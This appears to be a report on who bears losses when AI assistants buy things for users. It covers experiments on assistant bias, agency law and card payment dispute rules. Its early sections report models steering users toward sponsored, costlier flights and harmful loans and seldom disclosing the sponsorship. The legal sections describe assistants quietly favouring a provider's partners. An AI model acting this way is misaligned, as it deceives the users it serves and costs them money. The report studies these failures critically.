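The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed richer. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested a well-paid job and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. Richer users may mind the extra cost less, but they still get nothing in return for paying it.

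Other versions of the experiment more closely resemble the work of an assistant that can spend a user's money. When the user had already decided to buy from an airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in about nine out of ten trials. Claude 4.5 Opus was one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but in a test of disclosure it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored products likely to harm the user, such as predatory loans, 71% of the time.

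The researchers wrote the commercial nudge themselves, so their results show how models respond when a provider asks for favouritism, not whether any particular provider does. Providers have a growing reason to ask, though. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning money from them at a rate of about $100 million a year. An advertisement beside an answer is much less of a problem than a hidden preference within it, because the user can see the advertisement and ignore it.

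*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and looked for ways that users could protect themselves. The best was to add a request of roughly two dozen words, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and eliminated them in the OpenAI ones. However, it protects only users who know to add it. The paper also had difficulty reproducing the original rates from the published description alone, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

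Being steered doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five AI models. The researchers randomly chose some books to be "sponsored". *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results. Readers were much more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot actively promoted it than when the search page only ranked it near the top. But when the researchers offered to swap the book for $1, they found no significant sign that the chatbot's readers valued their books less.

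Using a dollar as the test is crude, and buying a mediocre novel costs little. But the models in the flight experiment recommended tickets at nearly double the price.

### Poor decisions, carried out correctly

Sometimes an assistant understands the task, has the information it needs and has no conflict of interest, but still loses money by making a decision that a sensible person would not.

PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI agent that ran a shop in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A till can process a price of zero like any other price, so each sale can go through without a technical error while the business loses all its stock.

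That agent was a seller, but a buyer's assistant faces similar pressure when it haggles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set up a market in which AI agents traded participants' belongings, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents wrote the listings, made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the participants returned only to swap the goods. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI*, Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, only the agents of participants chosen at random used it.

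The stronger model got better deals for the people it represented. Participants didn't know about this part of the experiment at first. A seller who doesn't know that the models differ sees a completed sale at a plausible price and can't tell that a better negotiator would have got more. If better models cost more, people who can't afford them may regularly get slightly worse deals.

Poor judgement is harder to identify in investing, where luck has a large effect on the outcome. In Case B, Maya's assistant lost 30% of an account that she had asked it to keep safe. It might have bought risky shares, which would be bad judgement whatever happened next. Or it might have bought a cautious mix of investments just before an unusually bad year. The balance would be $14,000 either way, so the trades matter more than the result when assessing the assistant's judgement.

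For the same reason, a short trading contest between AI models is weak evidence of which one to trust with savings. If six models traded at random, there would be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one finished among the luckiest 5% of random traders and looked like a gifted investor. Separating skill from luck would take many contests, in good markets and bad ones, and a record of how much risk each model took.

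### Right once or right every time

Most of these experiments report averages, but a user depends on the particular purchase the assistant is making. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) studied the difference between average and individual results. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants, and gave them to 18 AI models.

Given several tries, the models could get nearly every question right at least once. But they were often inconsistent, and could get a question wrong when the researchers asked it again or changed a small detail. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each try, for example, it will almost certainly be right at least once in four tries, but it has only a 66% chance of being right all four times.

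The exam suggests that a successful trial run is poor evidence of reliability, though it doesn't measure how often an assistant would order the right groceries. A user might watch an assistant book one train ticket correctly, turn off approval, and get a different result the next week from almost the same request. Even rare errors have many chances to occur under a standing mandate.

The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning was of limited help. This matters for assistants that work from pictures of web pages, since misreading a price or overlooking a tick box can cost money. Assistants that receive prices and terms as structured text should avoid many of those errors, though the mock-shop study shows that they would still have other biases.

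### How often it happens

This evidence doesn't show how often assistants make mistakes in ordinary use. Lobstar Wilde became famous because it had thousands of followers and made its transfers on a public ledger. When an assistant quietly accepts a $40 add-on, as Maya's does, the mistake is unlikely to be reported. Reported incidents therefore overrepresent losses that are large, public and strange.

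Simulations have the opposite problem, because researchers design them to produce the behaviour they want to study. Buecheler and colleagues let the models answer only "Left" or "Right", so a model couldn't ask the user a question or look in another shop. They also gave the sales pitch to only one of two matched products. In a real shop, both sellers might claim to have the best-selling headphones, and the claims could cancel out. A price-equivalent of 21.4% therefore doesn't mean that people who use assistants overpay by that much.

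Calculating an error rate requires the number of delegated tasks and the number that went wrong. Providers' records could supply the first number, but complaints and refund requests are a poor guide to the second because they leave out mistakes users haven't noticed. It would be better to pick completed tasks at random and ask users whether they would have agreed to them. Such an audit could have found Maya's insurance add-on in its first month.

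## Why is an assistant that acts for you not answerable to you?

When Maya's AI assistant buys her a ticket with an impossible connection, the law treats the purchase as hers, just as it would if a human assistant had bought it. But a human assistant would also owe her duties and might have to repay her, while software can't owe anyone anything. The user therefore takes on the burdens of having an agent without the usual protections, unless the law places the agent's duties on the company behind the software, which courts have not yet clearly done.

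### What a human agent owes

Suppose Maya had hired Tom, the office assistant who overspent on a courier, instead of using software to handle her affairs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship", so Tom would have to act loyally for Maya's benefit. Both would also have to consent to Tom acting for Maya and under her control.

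The duty of loyalty forbids more than theft. Tom may not take a commission from the insurer for signing Maya up to extra cover, or use her private information for his own purposes. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. He can't charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, even though she would receive what she asked for at a price she had accepted.

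Maya can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but Tom must first tell her everything that would reasonably affect her decision. Her consent must also cover a particular transaction, or a type of transaction she could reasonably expect. A line deep in Tom's contract that lets him take payments from anyone would probably not be enough.

Tom must also stay within his authority and follow Maya's lawful instructions. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, a textbook chapter, also lists duties to act with reasonable care, pass on important information and keep proper records of the principal's money. In Case A, a careful Tom would have checked whether Maya could make the connection. In Case B, he would have asked what "keep it safe" meant before risking $20,000 on his own interpretation. In Case C, he would have told her about the $40 add-on, and his records would have shown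 the charge every month.

If Tom breaches one of these duties, Maya can seek a remedy from him. If he had invested her money carefully and still lost some of it, though, he would owe her an explanation but probably no money.

The principal has obligations too. According to Riedl and Desai, Maya would have to reimburse Tom's expenses and protect him if someone sued him over work he had done properly.

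Desai (2026), a law review article on AI agents, opens with the Restatement's point that agency usually involves three parties: the principal, the agent and the outsiders with whom the agent deals. The rules of agency therefore make Tom's authorised deals binding between Maya and the airline, and also make Tom answerable to Maya. Software can deal with the airline in Tom's place, but Maya cannot seek her money back from it as she could from Tom.

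### Why software cannot owe the same duties

An agent has to be a legal person, a category that includes companies and children. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a child with basic physical and mental abilities can bind an adult to a contract that the child could not make alone. A computer program doesn't qualify because it can't have rights or obligations. DeMott compares it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

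Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that no AI system has yet become a legal person. They consider decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly on software, the closest exception. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise some of these as legal persons, but that status belongs to the organisation, not its software.

A provider can still train an assistant to behave as a good agent would. This may prevent many losses, but it gives Maya no claim against the assistant when the training fails.

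Riedl and Desai imagine an assistant told to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user sees a purchase within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. In another of their examples, no deal is involved. The assistant chooses the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the assistant acquired in training. Some users would happily pay the difference, but the assistant should have let them decide.

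**Obedience.** Assistants usually follow users' instructions, but the provider's instructions generally take priority. Riedl and Desai find this order in OpenAI's published rules for its models from February 2025. Tom would need Maya's informed consent to let another boss overrule her instructions.

Negligence requires someone who owed a duty of care, and the assistant owed none. A court can compare the assistant's ticket with one that a competent travel agent would have bought, but Maya would still have to show that a person or company behind the assistant was careless, even though nobody there saw her ticket.

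**Disclosure.** An assistant can keep a log and answer questions about what it did, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong. In the sponsored-flight experiment, one model almost never mentioned the sponsorship. A person who misleads a principal in this way can face legal consequences, but Maya cannot sue the assistant that wrote the log.

An AI assistant cannot compensate you for money it loses, because software owns nothing. Even the money in Lobstar Wilde's wallet could not legally belong to the bot. An assistant is also hard to punish. A financial adviser can lose a licence and Tom can lose his job, but cancelling an assistant mainly affects its provider.

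Economists suggest keeping human agents in line with measures such as paying them for good results, checking their work and penalising misconduct. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that these measures may not work for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Maya could review Tom's ten purchases at the end of a week, but she couldn't review every step taken by an assistant that works around the clock.

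### Why the user is still bound

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model state law from 1999 that lets people make contracts electronically. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that someone uses to act "without review or action by an individual". The term is misleading because such a program is not an agent in the sense that Tom is.

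The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". It also allows a program to form a contract with a person. So Maya can't get out of the ticket purchase just because she never saw the itinerary.

The rule makes sense because the airline has no practical way to know what Maya told her assistant. Riedl and Desai point out that if principals could keep their agents' good deals and reject the bad ones, outsiders would stop dealing with agents.

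UETA's official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. DeMott concludes that the user bears the consequences of a malfunction, even one that neither the user nor the designer anticipated. This can leave someone who uses software worse off than someone who employs a person. An employer may avoid liability for harm that an employee causes while on a "frolic" of their own, but DeMott explains that a malfunctioning program has no equivalent of a frolic.

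The contrast also appears in contract cases. In a case DeMott describes, Albert Arillotta used an email address at a company called Recovery Express to arrange a purchase of scrap railcars. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The court ruled for the company because an email address alone did not give the seller good reason to think Arillotta could buy railcars on the company's behalf. If Recovery Express's own purchasing software had placed the order, the seller could have argued that the order was the company's own act, without having to prove anyone's authority.

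Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read UETA as allowing customers to reverse an assistant's purchase if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and they stress that contract terms cannot remove this right. But the provision covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's software, such as entering the wrong quantity on a shop's website. It would probably not help Maya in Case A, because her own assistant chose the ticket and she made no error on the airline's website. The commentary leaves errors by machines mainly to the ordinary law of mistake.

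### Two court cases about computer errors

Courts were dealing with similar arguments long before UETA. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit considered the case of a driver whose car insurance had lapsed because he hadn't paid. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969, Bockhorst had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning, he posted a cheque for six months of premiums and told State Farm's local agent about the accident.

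The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. A computer there automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. On 18 November, State Farm told Bockhorst for the first time that he had no cover for the accident. The company argued that it had never intended to cover it, and that the reinstatement was just the unavoidable result of a computer process.

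The court held State Farm to the policy. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," it wrote.

The ruling was narrower than that sentence, which sounds like a rule that people must always accept what their computers do. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident before the computer issued the notice, and the company conceded that fuller information from its local agent would have prevented the error. The court blamed the staff's "errors and oversights", and held State Farm responsible for them even though a machine had done the processing.

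Maya has no staff, and she can't inspect or reprogram the model behind her assistant. Most of the people who built and configured the assistant work for the provider or the model maker. If the fault in Case A lies with those people, the reasoning in *Bockhorst* could help her against those companies, though it also makes it harder for her to reject the airline ticket.

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to make related changes to a program that collected market prices. B2C2 traded on the exchange using software that needed a fallback price to keep running if there were too few orders. That price was 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, while the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

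The exchange's software later closed out two customers' positions automatically by buying ether at the best price available. In 13 trades, the customers paid B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A court can sometimes undo a contract if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. But no human at either company knew about these trades when they happened. The majority therefore considered the state of mind of the person who programmed B2C2's software, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They concluded that he had set the price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, without knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, so the contracts stood.

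One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. B2C2's email to Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" is good evidence of what that would have been.

The majority's approach depends on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The programmer's knowledge is then useful evidence of why the program acted as it did. But no programmer decided that Maya's assistant should accept a one-hour connection. The model maker trained the model, the provider wrote background instructions and Maya typed a request. Their thoughts might reveal nothing about why the assistant chose this ticket.

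Mance's test is easier to apply to modern assistants because it concerns the deal itself, but it would still protect users mainly from obvious mistakes. Stern and Greenwood imagine an assistant that books a customer a trip to Paris, France, when her conference is in Paris, Texas. If the assistant's note to the French hotel mentions the conference in Texas, the customer could argue that the hotel should have noticed the mistake. Without the note, the hotel would see her as an ordinary guest.

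The law of mistake helps least when an assistant's decision is poor but plausible. In Case A, the airline sold a normal ticket at a normal price. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. That price is high, but it would not be enough to show the shop that something had gone wrong.

### Is the provider the real agent?

If software can't be Maya's agent, perhaps its provider is. A provider is a legal person with assets, and it may advertise that its product will act on the customer's behalf. Stern and Greenwood warn companies that offer such products to consider carefully whether they are becoming their customers' legal agents, because they would then owe those customers fiduciary duties. They also see a business opportunity for other companies willing to take on the role.

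This would make a large difference to users. A provider that earned commission from certain airlines would have to explain the arrangement to Maya and get her informed consent before steering her towards them. The provider might also be responsible for other companies' work, because under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a court treated the model maker as the provider's subagent, Maya would not have to prove which of the two companies had caused the error.

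Riedl and Desai argue that an assistant that secretly favours its provider's partners is partly working for the provider, but they do not claim that providers already owe these duties, and they treat liability as unresolved. Their main proposal is to train assistants to be loyal to the user, which they think could also give companies some legal protection. The weakness is that the provider would enforce a duty that may cost it money. Training would be more convincing if providers were also financially liable for disloyal assistants.

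Two recent cases offer some support for treating the company behind the software, rather than the software itself, as the agent. Blycha and colleagues note that in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US court let a claim proceed that a supplier of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. A court may therefore consider a software company an agent, but the claim concerned harm to a job applicant and didn't settle what the company owed its customers, the employers.

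In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading statements by its chatbot, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity. Users might welcome that decision as customers, but the same reasoning could make them responsible for what their own assistants say. Maya's assistant deals with airlines on her behalf, just as Air Canada's chatbot dealt with customers on behalf of the airline.

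The provider-as-agent argument faces three main objections.

- The provider may never have agreed to be an agent. It can describe itself in its terms as a supplier of software. Calling the relationship something else may not be decisive, since Blycha and colleagues explain that the legal consequences depend on how the law characterises the relationship. But a court would still need evidence that the provider had consented to act for Maya.
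- Maya may have too little control over the provider. In a case that DeMott discusses, a sponsor gave a website operator $8,000 but had no right to control what the operator published, so the operator was not the sponsor's agent. Maya can't tell a provider how to train its model. On the other hand, a broker's client can't tell the broker how to run the office either, and choosing the task, setting the limits and being able to stop the work may be control enough.
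- The provider may simply have sold a tool. A company that makes calculators doesn't become its customers' accountant.

The last objection is strong when an assistant only informs or recommends. It is weaker under a standing mandate, where the provider runs a continuing service on its own computers, decides when the assistant must ask for permission and can change the underlying model. But some users run their own assistants, as Nik Pash did with Lobstar Wilde. If they use freely available software on their own computers, there may be no provider to treat as the agent.

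Kolt's doubts about incentives and monitoring matter less if the duties fall on the company that provides the assistant. The company responds to the threat of paying damages, and it can look for errors across all its users' records. Interpretation would still be difficult, because a court might struggle to establish why the assistant made a particular decision. According to Blycha and colleagues, Kolt concludes that legal principles won't be enough without new infrastructure to put them into practice.

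The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a way around part of this difficulty in a 2024 essay, which describes AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They argue that the law should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold responsible the people and organisations that put the programs to use. Maya could then ask whether a reasonably careful travel agent would have bought the ticket, and would not need to know what went on inside the model.

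However, a standard for judging the ticket doesn't determine who should pay for it. Ayres and Balkin count both the designers and users of AI among the responsible parties. That works well when an assistant harms a stranger, who can seek compensation from either. It is less helpful when the injured person is the user, who is also one of the responsible parties.

Treating the provider as the agent is therefore plausible, especially for standing mandates, but it is not established law. Maya may have other claims against the provider, for breach of contract or a defective product, but those don't require the provider to put her interests first.

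### Who deserves the blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict what it will do. When a machine changes its behaviour through learning, its maker and operator may both lack enough control over what it does next to be responsible for it. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" and thought society would have to accept it or stop using such machines.

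People can be at fault for an accident without being able to foresee its details. Blycha and colleagues point out that negligence depends on whether someone could foresee the general kind of harm. Case A seems to leave a gap in responsibility because Maya could not have predicted the bad connection, and perhaps nobody at the provider could have either. But a provider can foresee that a travel assistant will sometimes choose impractical flights, and can test for this or require approval. If it did neither, it deserves some of the blame, so there is no gap. The case for a gap is stronger when a provider has tested its product carefully and a strange error still gets through.

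The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that people may be blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to deal with a confusing situation.

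An approval button can put a user in the same position. Suppose Maya's assistant had shown her only the ticket's price, date and destination, and asked her to approve it. If she had tapped "yes", the provider could point out that she approved the ticket, even though the screen didn't show the connection. Her approval would have made her look more responsible without giving her much more control. An approval should therefore count against a user only to the extent that she had the information and time to make a real decision.

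Elish's idea fits users less well in one respect, because a pilot has to work with whatever automation the airline has installed, while Maya chose to use an assistant and enjoyed the time it saved her. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley bases agency law on the similar idea that someone who chooses to act through an agent should not escape the foreseeable consequences. Otherwise, people could enjoy the benefits of delegation and leave everyone else with the costs.

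This is a good reason for Maya to bear some responsibility, but how much depends on what she chose. In Case B, she set no limit on losses, which was careless even if the assistant's trades were worse. In Case A, she gave a reasonable instruction and left out a detail that most travellers would expect a competent booker to consider. In Case C, she set a monthly limit on her household bills, which is different from choosing to buy any insurance that costs less.

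Someone choosing a human assistant can ask for references, but Maya couldn't look up how often AI assistants buy unusable tickets, because providers don't publish those figures. The provider also chose to sell an assistant that could spend money without approval, and it profits from doing so. Dalley's reasoning would therefore give the provider a share of the foreseeable costs too.

The argument from choice is most persuasive as a defense of the airline's claim to payment, since the airline had no part in Maya's decision to delegate. It doesn't explain why she should have no recourse against whoever supplied the assistant. If she had hired Tom instead, she would still have had to pay for the ticket, but hiring him would not have excused his carelessness in buying it.

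## Who pays when an assistant buys the wrong thing?

The user usually pays when an assistant buys the wrong thing, unless the merchant agrees to a refund. A credit card gives the user the best chance of getting the money back, and if they do, the merchant normally bears the loss. Banks seldom bear it, and payment rules don't require the assistant's provider to cover any of it.

### How a bank decides a dispute

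Maya would start with the bank that issued her card. Visa refers cardholders with questions about a transaction to their issuer, because its rules govern the financial institutions in its network. The issuer has to work out whether Maya authorised the payment and, if she did, whether the merchant supplied what it had agreed to.

If a thief had used Maya's card to buy a ticket, the payment would be unauthorised and US law would limit her loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* gives the usual caps as $50 for a credit card and up to $500 for a debit card, if the customer reports the problem in time. The card networks go further, promising "zero liability" for unauthorised payments, subject to conditions. If Maya had bought the ticket herself and the airline had never issued it, the payment would be authorised, but she could still ask for a chargeback because she didn't get what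 she paid for.

The issuer generally credits the customer first and then tries to recover the money from the merchant's bank, which passes the cost to the merchant. The merchant can contest the dispute with evidence. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants contest chargebacks, explains that a dispute's category depends on what the customer claims. The airline could therefore face either an allegation of fraud or a complaint about its service over the same ticket.

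Maya let an assistant buy a ticket, and it chose a bad one. That complaint fits neither category well. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, found no code for assistants' purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides. The dispute files also have no field for the user's instructions.

### Did the user authorise the payment?

The legal test in the United States depends on how the user paid.

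Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit from it. Apparent authority matters most here, because it can exist even when someone breaks the cardholder's private instructions. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let the chief pilot of its leased jet buy fuel with its card for its executives' flights. He also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. A US appeals court held the company responsible, because giving him the card had led fuel sellers to believe he could use it.

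A merchant that receives valid card details from Maya's assistant is in a similar position to those fuel sellers, because it can't see the budget she typed into a chat window. Goodwin concludes that the test "arguably covers" an assistant that exceeds its actual authority.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A transfer made with only apparent authority can therefore count as unauthorised, but not if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a relative or colleague who is allowed to make some transfers but also makes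 others. The consumer is fully liable for those other transfers until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of someone who tells an assistant to replace a filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. The payment probably counts as authorised because she gave the assistant access to her account, even though she would never have agreed to the purchase. Any spending limits she set are therefore almost irrelevant to her dispute with the bank.

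Wire transfers and commercial payments come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that every state has adopted in much the same form. The bank and the customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment even if she didn't authorise it. Article 4A makes an exception when the customer can prove that the order came from an outsider who did not get access through her, but Maya gave her assistant access by connecting it to her account.

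### Is an AI assistant a "person"?

Maya might argue that Regulation E's exclusion can't apply to her, because it concerns transfers by a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither.

But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer started it. If software doesn't count as a person, Maya appears to have made the payment herself, using the assistant as a tool. If the provider counts as the person who made it, the exclusion applies because she gave the provider access to her account. Either way, the bank doesn't have to refund her.

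The user would have a better argument that a purchase was unauthorized if she had never given the assistant general access. Some payment systems give an assistant a token that works only for one merchant and one total. If the assistant somehow used such a system to buy something else, she could argue that she had given access only for the approved purchase and that nobody had authority to make the other one. This reading of the regulation is plausible but untested.

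Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin calls the user's responsibility to the bank "largely settled" once she has handed her credentials to a third party, whether human or AI. It makes exceptions if she has told the bank that the permission is over or if the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) followed a two-day meeting of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. It says that it is unclear how existing consumer protection rules apply, and concludes only that consumers "may be liable" for their assistants' mistakes.

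Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they could end up paying instead, and gives the example of an assistant that orders 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card. Regulation E requires banks to correct several kinds of "error", including "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. The customer might therefore claim that the transfer was incorrect, even if she accepts that she gave the assistant access. The problem with this argument is that the bank sent the right amount to the right restaurant and had no part in the mistaken order.

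Lande also asks whether a customer could argue that she was tricked into giving the assistant access by a promise that it would not buy 260 of anything. That might work against a fraudulent product, but it would be hard to show that an honest provider whose assistant makes mistakes had tricked anyone. Lande's remaining point is that a customer must show she got no benefit from the payment. This requirement hurts users who receive something usable, because someone who pays double for a working filter has still received at least some benefit.

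Goodwin's reading is probably right for a user who freely gives an assistant her debit card number. But "largely settled" seems too strong, because the rules were written for people who lend their cards to other people, and regulators haven't yet said how they apply to software. The Consumer Bankers Association is also cautious, even though its members would save money if users were clearly liable.

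The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, has come close to addressing this question once. In August 2025 it began reconsidering who may access a consumer's financial data as her representative, and whether that representative should owe her a fiduciary duty. As FBT Gibbons points out, this could change which companies can offer assistants, but it wouldn't settle who pays for a purchase that an assistant was allowed to make but made badly.

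### Did the merchant supply what it agreed to?

A user who authorised a credit card payment can still dispute it under Regulation Z if she didn't accept the goods or services or the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. Regulation E gives debit card users no similar right, so they depend on chargeback rules that the card networks have added voluntarily.

The product has to match what the merchant promised, not what the user told her assistant to buy. If an assistant buys a rucksack that is too small for the user's laptop, but the listing gave the correct dimensions, the merchant has delivered what it promised. Regulation Z's commentary also excludes disputes about the quality of goods that the customer has accepted, so a user who sends the rucksack straight back is in a stronger position than one who uses it for a month.

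Goodwin expects some users to present ordinary regret as a failure of delivery. Someone who dislikes the assistant's choice has a reason to claim that she never accepted it. Assistants also make regret more likely because they remove the moment when a shopper would stop to think. If the issuer investigates and sides with the customer, in practice the merchant loses the money.

Merchants have reason to worry about disputes over assistants' purchases, which count towards the limits in Visa's monitoring programme like any others. According to Chargeflow, a merchant in the United States can enter the programme if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and they reach 1.5% of its online card sales. But Chargeflow earns its fees from merchants who fear chargebacks, and it acknowledges that nobody has published a dispute rate for assistants' orders. It isn't known whether users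 file or win many of these disputes.

### When the bank pays instead of the merchant

In a fraud claim, the loss can shift from the merchant to the card issuer if the issuer authenticated the buyer. Online shops often request this check through 3-D Secure, which lets the issuer review details such as the buyer's device and location. If something looks unusual, the issuer asks for extra proof, such as a code sent by text message.

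Authentication works poorly with assistants. FBT Gibbons explains that the card issuer sees an internet address in a data centre and no typing or movement on a screen, so it asks for more proof. The assistant can't receive a code by phone or provide a fingerprint, so the purchase fails or the merchant goes ahead without the authentication that would have protected it.

The networks also divide online payments into those the cardholder makes and those the merchant takes later under an existing agreement, such as a subscription. An assistant's purchase can fit neither category. When Maya's assistant chooses the airline, Maya isn't present, and she may have no existing agreement with that airline. Such a payment is harder to authenticate, so the merchant is more likely to bear a fraud loss.

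Newer systems avoid this problem by giving a registered assistant its own digital signature and a substitute card number. According to Chargeflow, the issuer typically carries the fraud risk on such payments, but that helps only with claims that nobody authorised the purchase. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the large payment processor Worldpay, describes the split of liability between merchant, issuer and provider as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud.

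PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases by AI assistants that customers have given their card numbers. Assistants were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Chase credit cards do work in the wallet that OpenAI launched in November, so the bank seems to object mainly to assistants that hold a real card number and look like any other buyer.

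### What the card networks promise

Visa has the most explicit rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for assistants' payments to 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow, rule 4.1.23.10 in the 24 October edition makes the cardholder responsible for any action a registered provider takes. TinyFish quotes Visa's phrase "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Chargeflow and TinyFish are both second-hand sources with something to sell, but their accounts agree on the substance.

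Providers have duties under the same set of rules. Chargeflow lists several:

- They must get the cardholder's consent and check her identity before an assistant stores a card or acts on her instructions.
- The instructions must have an expiry date, and the assistant may buy only within the criteria that the cardholder set.
- A confirmation of each order must remain available for at least 120 days.

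A provider whose assistant ignores a user's budget has therefore broken Visa's rules, and Visa can remove it from the programme, but this doesn't refund the user. According to Chargeflow, the cardholder is responsible for any of the provider's actions, with no exception for those that break her criteria. Visa also has no special procedure for disputes and doesn't explain how much weight an issuer should give the rule.

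A private rule can't take away rights that Congress gave cardholders. If a payment is unauthorised under Regulation Z, Maya's liability stays capped at $50 whatever Visa's rulebook says. But an issuer could cite the rule when refusing to apply the zero-liability protection that card companies offer voluntarily to an assistant's purchase. The rule applies only to registered providers, so it doesn't cover a user who pastes her card number into an unregistered assistant, although her bank may block the payment.

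Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention AI agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme issues substitute card credentials tied to a particular registered assistant and records what the buyer intended to buy. Chargeflow found nothing on the Agent Pay pages about how Mastercard will handle disputes. For now, disputes depend on rules written for human buyers.

In April 2026, American Express announced a more generous policy, Agent Purchase Protection, which will cover charges caused by an assistant's error. According to the company's web page *The next generation of commerce*, the customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express and use a registered assistant. The assistant must have sent American Express a record of the intended purchase that the customer authenticated, and the error must be a departure from that record. The customer must also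 try to return the purchase where possible before claiming. The cover would then pay the full price and other reasonable costs that follow directly from the error.

Suppose Maya's record gave a travel date of 12 June and the assistant bought a non-refundable $900 ticket for 12 July. American Express's cover seems meant for this kind of mistake. The company can offer it without needing thousands of other banks to agree, because it is the card issuer, the network and the merchant's bank.

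But the cover may not apply when the customer's intention is subjective or can't be verified, and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. An assistant is most useful for instructions like these because they need the most judgement. The problem in Case A is different, because the ticket matched the date, destination and budget, and so didn't depart from anything Maya had put in the record.

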